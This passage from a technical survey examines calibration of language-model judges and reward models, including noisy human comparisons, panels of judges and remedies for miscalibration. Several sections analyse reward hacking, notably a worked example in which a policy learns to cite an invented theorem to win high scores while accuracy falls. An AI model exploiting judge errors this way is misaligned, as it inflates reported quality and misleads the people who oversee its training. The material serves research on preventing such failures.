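For a yes-or-no verdict, the judge's score is the log-odds of its answering yes, so computing the score requires only reading or estimating the probability of a yes. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, the researchers estimate this probability by asking it several times and counting the verdicts, because the reasoning can vary and affects the verdict. They then fit β and γ by a logistic regression of the human ratings on the judge's scores and the features. The same procedure works for ratings with several ordered grades.

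Suppose the fit gives β = 2, and long responses add 0.8 to the judge's score. The judge outputs yes for a long response with probability 0.9, which is log-odds of 2.2. Subtracting 0.8 and dividing by 2 gives 0.7. If a score of zero means even odds for people, this corresponds to a probability of 0.67 that a person would say yes. For a short response, the same 0.9 becomes 0.75.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six language models as judges on two benchmarks, BigGen Bench and Chatbot Arena. Bridge improved on the judges' uncorrected probabilities in accuracy, calibration and KL divergence, all measured against human ratings. The predictions improved even when the correction used no features and changed only the scale.

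The method also gives a confidence interval for each γ, which can show whether, for example, length affects the judge differently from people. Such a difference may not be the judge's mistake, since people have biases too, as Maia Polo and colleagues point out. They add that removing a preference the judge shares with people would make them agree less. Because Bridge adjusts the judge's ratings to match people's, it will add a bias to them if people overrate confident answers and the judge does not.

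### Combining many judges

Li (2026) argues in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that keeping only the most accurate judges is often a mistake if the aim is a good probability and some correct answers are available for calibration. The target is correctness, or at least the verdict that a benchmark records as correct.

For example, suppose two responses are equally likely to be the better one. A strong judge picks the better one 90% of the time and a weak judge does so 60% of the time, with independent errors. The strong judge's choice is always the best guess, so the weak judge adds nothing to accuracy. But the strong judge's choice is right with probability 0.93 when the weak judge agrees and 0.86 when it disagrees. Stating these probabilities instead of 0.90 every time lowers the expected Brier score from 0.0900 to 0.0887. The gain is small, but a large panel can have many such judges. Even a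 judge that is usually wrong can help, as such a rater can in Raykar and colleagues' model.

Li proves that additional judges never worsen the expected Brier score of someone who knows exactly how to interpret their verdicts. In practice, one has to learn how to interpret the verdicts from labelled comparisons. Li's experiments weight each judge's verdict according to its record on those comparisons, then adjust the combined probability with a three-parameter correction. They use half of each benchmark for learning (175 comparisons for the smallest and about 1,500 for the largest) and the other half for testing, and average the results over 100 random splits.

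The table compares all judges with the five most accurate, using the same weighting and correction for both. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the right answer.

| Benchmark | Comparisons | Judges | Loss with the best five | Loss with all judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 350 | 38 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 104 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 174 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
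| LLMBar | 419 | 53 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

Using all the judges was better on every benchmark. It was also better than using only the best three on every benchmark, though using only the best ten did better in one case, on LLMBar. Without the final correction, dropping weak judges could improve accuracy and sometimes the loss, so the advice to keep weak judges depends on having labels to calibrate with.

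These losses are all remarkably small. A loss of 0.006 means a typical probability of 0.994 for the right answer, and 0.013 means 0.987. On JudgeBench, Li and colleagues list an accuracy of 51% for GPT-4o when it had to judge each pair in both orders, yet the panel typically gives the right answer a probability of 0.984. The result deserves independent confirmation. It also provides little evidence of how well the panel handles questions that most judges get wrong, because such questions must have been rare in these tests.

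Those questions matter most when the judges are language models trained on similar text. Li removed duplicate judges from the same model family and found that the advantage persisted, so near-copies are less likely to explain it. But judges from different families can still favor the same fluent wrong answers. Calibration can lower the panel's confidence in unanimous verdicts, but it cannot identify the wrong ones from the verdicts alone. The same limit applies to human errors tied to content.

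## Ratings-trained models as reward models

The judges in the previous section scored existing texts. A *reward model* is a judge whose scores are used to train another model, the *policy*, to write texts that score higher. Its errors are more serious because training can lead the policy towards texts that the reward model overrates.

### Probabilities from comparisons

Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The *Bradley-Terry model* gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) and turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first:

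$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2\mid x)=\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The gap is therefore the log-odds that people prefer the first response. A gap of 0 means people choose each response half the time, and a gap of 2.2 means 90% choose the first. Training minimizes cross-entropy against people's choices, so the best gap for a pair is the log-odds of the first response's vote share, and a Bradley-Terry model that fits well is calibrated to raters.

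The reward gap between two responses measures how much people agree on which is better, not how much better it is. The gap is 2.9 if 95% of people prefer an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, but only 0.4 if 60% prefer a correct answer to one with a subtle mistake.

The scores are comparable only within a prompt. Suppose two answers to a maths question score 5 and 3, and two poems written for another prompt score 1 and −1. Adding 10 to both poems' scores would not change the gap between them and would fit the comparisons equally well, so we cannot tell from the data whether the first maths answer is better than the first poem. Applying σ to a single score also does not give the probability that an answer is correct. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tried this with a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. The model predicted 0.90 for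 answers of which 47% were correct.

### What noise does to the scores

Suppose raters accidentally press the wrong button on 10% of comparisons. If a share p of them prefer the first response, it gets a share 0.8p + 0.1 of the votes. This is the same pull towards 0.5 as in the Bayesian sampler.

| Share who prefer the first response | Gap | Share of votes after flips | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
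| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.89 | 2.11 |

The flips preserve the order of the responses but shrink the gaps between them, and the largest gaps shrink most. The gap between two directly compared responses can't exceed 2.2, because the worse response always gets at least 10% of the votes.

Flips also make the votes violate the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C. The formula then predicts that 99% prefer A to C. If 10% of votes are flipped, the three vote shares become 82%, 82% and 89%. Score gaps of 1.52 between A and B and between B and C would fit the first two shares but imply 95% for A over C. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit has gaps of 1.28 and predicts 78%, 78% and 93%, so the fitted model isn't calibrated even to the noisy votes.

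Other kinds of noise do less damage. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) divides every gap by a temperature, so that people make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. Doubling the temperature halves every gap, so accuracy on a pair that people judged correctly 90% of the time falls to 75%. This keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and changes only the scale. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) also concentrates its simulated errors on close calls and describes this as more realistic than uniform flips. That seems right for errors raters make because a comparison is hard, but not for errors they make because they have stopped reading the responses.

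With enough comparisons, noise of this kind averages out. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), drawing 300,000 labels from a Bradley-Terry model changed 33.6% of them. The results followed the same trend as with clean labels, but less closely, and the researchers suspect that noisy labels require more data before the trend becomes clear.

### How unreliable the comparisons were in Anthropic-HH

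Anthropic-HH is a widely used dataset in which people compared pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness or harmlessness. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) checked its labels against eight highly ranked reward models. For 7% of the comparisons, all eight models gave the higher score to the response the rater rejected. For another 19%, only one to three models agreed with the rater. Together, these two groups made up 39% of the harmlessness comparisons and 21% of the helpfulness comparisons.

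These figures are not error rates, because the eight models also learned from preference data and may share mistakes. Three people therefore examined 160 comparisons, and could also call both responses good or both bad. In one example, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The original rater preferred a response that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys.

Such slips accounted for 64% of the analysed cases in which all eight models and at least two of the three new raters disagreed with the original label. Even if slips explained the same share of all comparisons on which all eight models disagreed with the rater, they would make up less than 5% of the dataset. Much of the remaining unreliability arose because some questions depended on personal taste, and people differed in which qualities they valued and how strictly they applied them. In other pairs, both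 responses were harmful or both were irrelevant, so the original rater had to choose arbitrarily.

Yeh and colleagues used these findings to clean the data automatically. They reversed the labels that all eight models opposed, removed the harmlessness comparisons with low agreement, and kept the rest. A model trained on the cleaned data won or tied against one trained on the original data on 77% of 100 prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. Accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but each model was tested on its own test set, and cleaned labels are easier to predict. The method can remove labelling slips, but it also removes correct human judgements when the eight models share a mistake.

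Other work changes the training method instead of the labels. If the flip rate is known, replacing σ(gap) with 0.8σ(gap) + 0.1 in the loss recovers the original gaps in the example above. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that such methods can be brittle because the error rates are hard to identify. For role-playing dialogue, where quality is a matter of taste, *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) instead adjusts the required gap between responses. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adds a model of how well each rater can judge each comparison. In its tests, this led reward models to give more weight to factual accuracy, presumably because votes from people who could not check the facts counted for less.

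### Why the policy needs calibrated rewards

A reward model could output the probability that an answer is correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor argue that such a reward is better for training if it is calibrated, because calibrated rewards are comparable across prompts and are lower when the judge is uncertain.

Suppose a change in the policy raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.5 to 0.7 on one question and lowers it from 0.99 to 0.95 on another. The change is worth making, since it raises the expected number of correct answers across the two questions by 0.16. If the reward is the probability of being correct, the total reward also rises by 0.16. If the reward is the log-odds, the first question gains 0.85 and the second loses 1.65, so training would discourage the change.

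When scores are used as rewards, only the score differences between answers to the same prompt matter. Adding 0.2 to every score for one prompt doesn't favour any answer over another, and common training methods subtract the prompt's average score anyway. Scores are therefore comparable across prompts if a difference of 0.1 has the same value for every prompt.

Suppose the policy can answer a question with a guess that is right 60% of the time or a derivation that is right 90% of the time. A calibrated judge that can tell them apart gives them rewards of 0.6 and 0.9. A judge that gives full reward to any answer more likely right than wrong rewards both equally, so training doesn't favor the derivation.

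If the judge is calibrated to raters and not to outcomes, both advantages still apply, but they apply to rater approval. The policy then learns to produce answers that more people would accept.

### Why calibration does not survive optimisation

A judge that does not change may be perfectly calibrated on a policy's answers before the policy is trained and badly calibrated afterwards. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 answers that a judge scores 0.9 are right, and that 10 of the 1,000 belong to a type that is always wrong, such as answers that cite an invented theorem. The other 990 are right 91% of the time. If training raises the always-wrong type to half of the answers scored 0.9, only about 45% of the answers with that score will be right.

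For example, suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard. On easy questions, 99% of the policy's answers score 0.9 and are right 91% of the time. On hard questions, 1% of the answers cite an invented theorem and score 0.9. All the remaining answers score 0.1 and are right 10% of the time. The judge is then calibrated at both scores.

Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, measured by KL divergence and multiplied by a coefficient β. The policy that does best under this penalty is

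$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this change exponential tilting and points out that it moves the policy's answers away from the data on which the reward model learned. The table applies the formula to the example.

| Policy | Always-wrong type among answers scored 0.9 | Right among answers scored 0.9 | Average reward | Right among all answers |
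|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 90% | 0.50 | 50% |
| β = 1 | 2% | 89% | 0.51 | 50% |
| β = 0.2 | 26% | 67% | 0.64 | 49% |
| β = 0.05 | 50% | 45% | 0.90 | 45% |

Training changes little on easy questions, because almost every answer already scored 0.9. On hard questions, only answers that use the invented theorem score 0.9, so training raises their share from 1% to nearly all answers. The average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.90 while the share of right answers falls.

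Under this formula, training multiplies the probability of all equally scored answers to one prompt by the same factor, so a judge calibrated on each prompt separately would stay calibrated. The judge in the example was calibrated only on average over prompts, which is also what ECE usually measures. Real training is riskier than the formula suggests, because a policy may learn a trick that raises its score on every prompt more easily than it learns to solve the problems. Raters' systematic errors, such as a preference for fluent claims, make many such tricks possible.

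### Picking the highest of several scores

Noise causes a different problem by inflating the score of the selected answer. Suppose a policy writes four answers that each have a 0.6 chance of being right, and the judge's scores are 0.6 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the four scores will be about 0.70 on average, and the highest of 100 would be about 0.85. The selected answer is no worse than the others, but its score is too high because selection favours upward errors.

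Scoring the winner again with fresh noise reveals this, since the second score averages 0.6, but scoring the invented theorem again would give another 0.9. Fresh noise also averages out during training because no type of answer benefits from it consistently, while the policy can learn to exploit an error that the judge makes every time.

Selection can also fail because the scores barely separate the answers to a prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 rate four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. Across all responses, its ratings correlated at 0.47 with a set of reference scores. Picking the response that GPT-5 rated highest for each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random pick. This method found the best response 32% of the time, compared with about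 25% for a random pick.

The main reason is that 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts and only 19% between responses to the same prompt. A judge that gave all four responses to a prompt their average reference score would correlate with the reference scores at 0.9 and be perfectly calibrated to them, but it would be useless for choosing between the responses. Once Landesberg removed the differences between prompts, GPT-5's correlation fell to 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different ratings, so two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time.

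Landesberg also tried recalibrating five judges. A correction that preserved the order of the ratings raised their overall correlations by about 23% on average but hardly changed how well they selected responses, because it cannot reorder the responses to a prompt. This is a warning about calibrated rewards in general, since policies also learn from differences between responses to the same prompt.

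Asking GPT-5 to directly compare two responses helped more. On 7,000 pairs, this reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%, though 500 of them included a deliberately bad response. The advantage disappeared in a test with four responses and a fixed computing budget. Landesberg did not train a policy and acknowledges that the reference scores are imperfect proxies for quality.

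### A calibrated reward during training

Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy with a calibrated judge and measured whether the judge stayed calibrated. The judge is a language model with about 26 billion parameters that reads a maths problem and an answer and gives the probability that the answer is correct. They average this probability over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then adjust it with a slope and a shift on the log-odds scale. They fitted the slope and shift on 1,024 answers by four other models (the abstract says about a hundred labels), using the answer key to mark each answer correct or incorrect. The experiment therefore tests whether calibration to outcomes survives training, but not whether human ratings could have provided that calibration.

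The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model. In each of 100 training steps, it wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems, and training favoured the answers that scored above their group's average. Other runs differed only in the reward. One used an ordinary language model judge of similar size, built on the same base model and calibrated on the same labels. Another used the answer key, and a third used random numbers. The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems.

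| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random numbers | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The policy trained about as well with the calibrated judge as with the answer key. The researchers say the calibrated judge's advantage over the ordinary judge is within the margin of error.

Calibration held fairly well over this short training. On the 25,600 answers the policy wrote, the judge had an ECE of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge. Its average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's actual accuracy, so the policy did not learn to inflate its reward. The KL penalty was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, so the small number of steps probably limited the policy more than the penalty did.

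When the researchers trained a policy only on the 1,758 problems it mostly got wrong, the judge was poorly calibrated. It gave an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. The policy still improved to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the same problems with the answer key.

Both errors are to be expected when the share of right answers changes, even if the policy does not cheat. In the data used for the correction, 36% of the answers were right. If the judge's evidence is equally informative everywhere, a score of 0.5 in that data corresponds to 0.27 where 17% of answers are right. On the full set of problems, the policy was right far more than 36% of the time, and the judge's scores were too low. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating on about a hundred labelled hard answers.

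The experiment does not show how much calibration contributed to the policy's improvement. Both judges went through the same correction, and no run used the better judge's uncorrected probabilities. That judge was also better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, which could explain its results. The evidence comes from one run per reward, on mathematics only, with a judge built by the researchers' company.

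### Reward models that favour confident wording

A reward model can also damage the policy's calibration. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang et al., 2025) appended random confidence scores from 0 to 10 to pairs of responses and gave them to existing reward models. One model normally scored the worse response higher in 8% of pairs, but this rose to 59% when the worse response stated high confidence and the better one stated low confidence. Given two copies of the same bad response, another model scored the more confident copy higher 94% of the time.

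The researchers propose two changes to PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The first, PPO-M, trains the reward model further on two copies of each response, one stating high confidence and one stating low confidence, so that it learns to prefer the confident copy of a good response and the unconfident copy of a bad one. After this training, the reward model preferred the confident copy of a bad response 38% of the time, down from 94%. It also preferred the confident copy of a good response less often, 64% of the time instead of 97%.

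The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence from the response, obtains a reward r̂ for the rest, and compares this with a running average r̄ of past rewards. With the settings in the paper, and the confidence s rescaled to between 0 and 1, the adjusted reward r satisfies

$$r-\bar r=2s\,(\hat r-\bar r)$$

High confidence therefore doubles the gain from an above-average response and the loss from a below-average one, while zero confidence cancels both.

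This is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose the policy assigns a response a 0.7 chance of scoring 1 above average and a 0.3 chance of scoring 1 below. Its expected gain is 0.8s, which is largest when it states full confidence rather than 0.7. The running average also combines scores from different prompts, but Bradley-Terry scores are comparable only within a prompt. A good answer would therefore count as bad if all answers to its prompt scored low.

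Despite these flaws, both methods usually reduced overconfidence. The table shows the ECE of Llama3-8B's stated confidence, measured against correct answers, when the model reasoned before answering.

| Test | Before PPO | PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.437 | 0.257 | 0.191 | 0.155 |
| SciQ | 0.094 | 0.086 | 0.039 | 0.018 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.193 | 0.177 | 0.156 | 0.117 |
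| TruthfulQA | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.428 | 0.329 |
| Object counting | 0.455 | 0.365 | 0.286 | 0.253 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.464 | 0.431 | 0.433 | 0.380 |

Ordinary PPO lowered the ECE on five of the six tests in this table, although Leng and colleagues say it makes calibration worse. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, closer to the model's stated confidence, which is nearly always high. The gains from PPO-C also come more from lower confidence than from better judgement. Its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than ordinary PPO's on three tests and worse on the other three.

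### Several reward models for people who disagree

A single reward model can represent disagreement about which response is better, but training a policy on its scores does not preserve that disagreement. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A and 40% prefer B. A Bradley-Terry model can represent this split with a reward gap of about 0.4, but A still has the higher score, so a policy optimized strongly enough for this reward will produce A nearly every time.

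*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training several reward models instead. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of models that score one response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. In the example, models with 60% of the total weight would score A higher. Each model could be used to train a separate policy, and a system could then show a user several answers or choose a policy at random according to the weights.

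They prove that about 1/ε models, up to a constant factor, are enough for an average squared error of ε. One can see why by imagining k models that each copy the preferences of a randomly chosen person. For a pair on which people split 60 to 40, the expected squared error would be 0.24/k, or 0.03 for eight models. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so the researchers train the models one after another, fitting each to the error left by the earlier ones.

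The researchers tried this with eight models on each of four datasets. When each model simply picks one response, two to four models were often enough to match the vote shares on new prompts better than any single model could. That is a low standard, because a single model that picks one response has an error of 0.16 on every pair with a 60-to-40 vote, while a Bradley-Terry model that gives a probability of 0.6 has none. The comparison is fair for policies that follow the ordering of the scores, but the researchers did not train any policies.

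The models may not correspond to real groups of people. If half of the raters prefer the first of two jokes and half prefer the first of two tax plans, the vote shares do not show whether they are the same people. Because pairwise calibration is measured against raters' preferences, a calibrated set of models also reproduces popular misconceptions.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to collect fresh ratings of what the policy currently writes. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) does something similar with real outcomes. One model proposes ways to improve a language model, and another predicts the gain from each proposal, which serves as the reward. Predicted gains can rise without real ones, so the researchers periodically carry out some of the highest-rated proposals and add the results to the predictor's records. The extra work depends on how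 many proposals they carry out, not how many the policy generates.

Checking the highest-scoring answers focuses effort on the kinds of answers the policy is learning to produce, but catching a problem early still takes many checks. If 1% of the answers scored 0.9 belong to the always-wrong type, about 300 checks are needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one. For the critiques in LMCA, 300 expert checks would take 25 to 75 hours. (As of its August 2026 report, the conceptual reasoning judge trained on LMCA had not yet been used as a reward.) Once the type makes up half of these answers, a handful of checks will reveal it. Fresh ratings help only if the raters recognize the problem. If they also believe the invented theorem is real, their ratings will confirm the judge's score.

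Another remedy is to lower the reward when the reward model is uncertain. One can train several reward models and subtract a multiple of the spread of their scores from the average. If they score an answer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.28, so subtracting one standard deviation leaves 0.42. The penalty also discourages good answers that are unusual, and it has little effect when the models all make the same mistake, which can happen because they are trained on the same ratings. Halpern and colleagues' models should not be used this way, because their spread represents disagreement among people, and the penalty would push the policy away from any answer on which opinions differ.

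*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the neglect of uncertainty as a major weakness of standard training on human feedback. It presents a method that fits the reward model to the comparisons while accounting for how much the best possible policy would gain over a reference policy under that model. If the gain is penalized and two reward models fit the comparisons equally well, the method prefers the one with the smaller gain. Measuring the gain relative to a reference policy cancels any constant added to all the scores for a prompt. However, the comparisons alone do not determine how strong the penalty should be.

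The simplest remedy is to optimise less, by raising β or stopping training earlier. In the example with the invented theorem, β = 1 keeps the judge almost calibrated, but the share of right answers rises by only 0.2 percentage points. Choosing β well requires outcomes, because someone who saw only the average reward would choose β = 0.05, which gives the highest reward but the fewest right answers.
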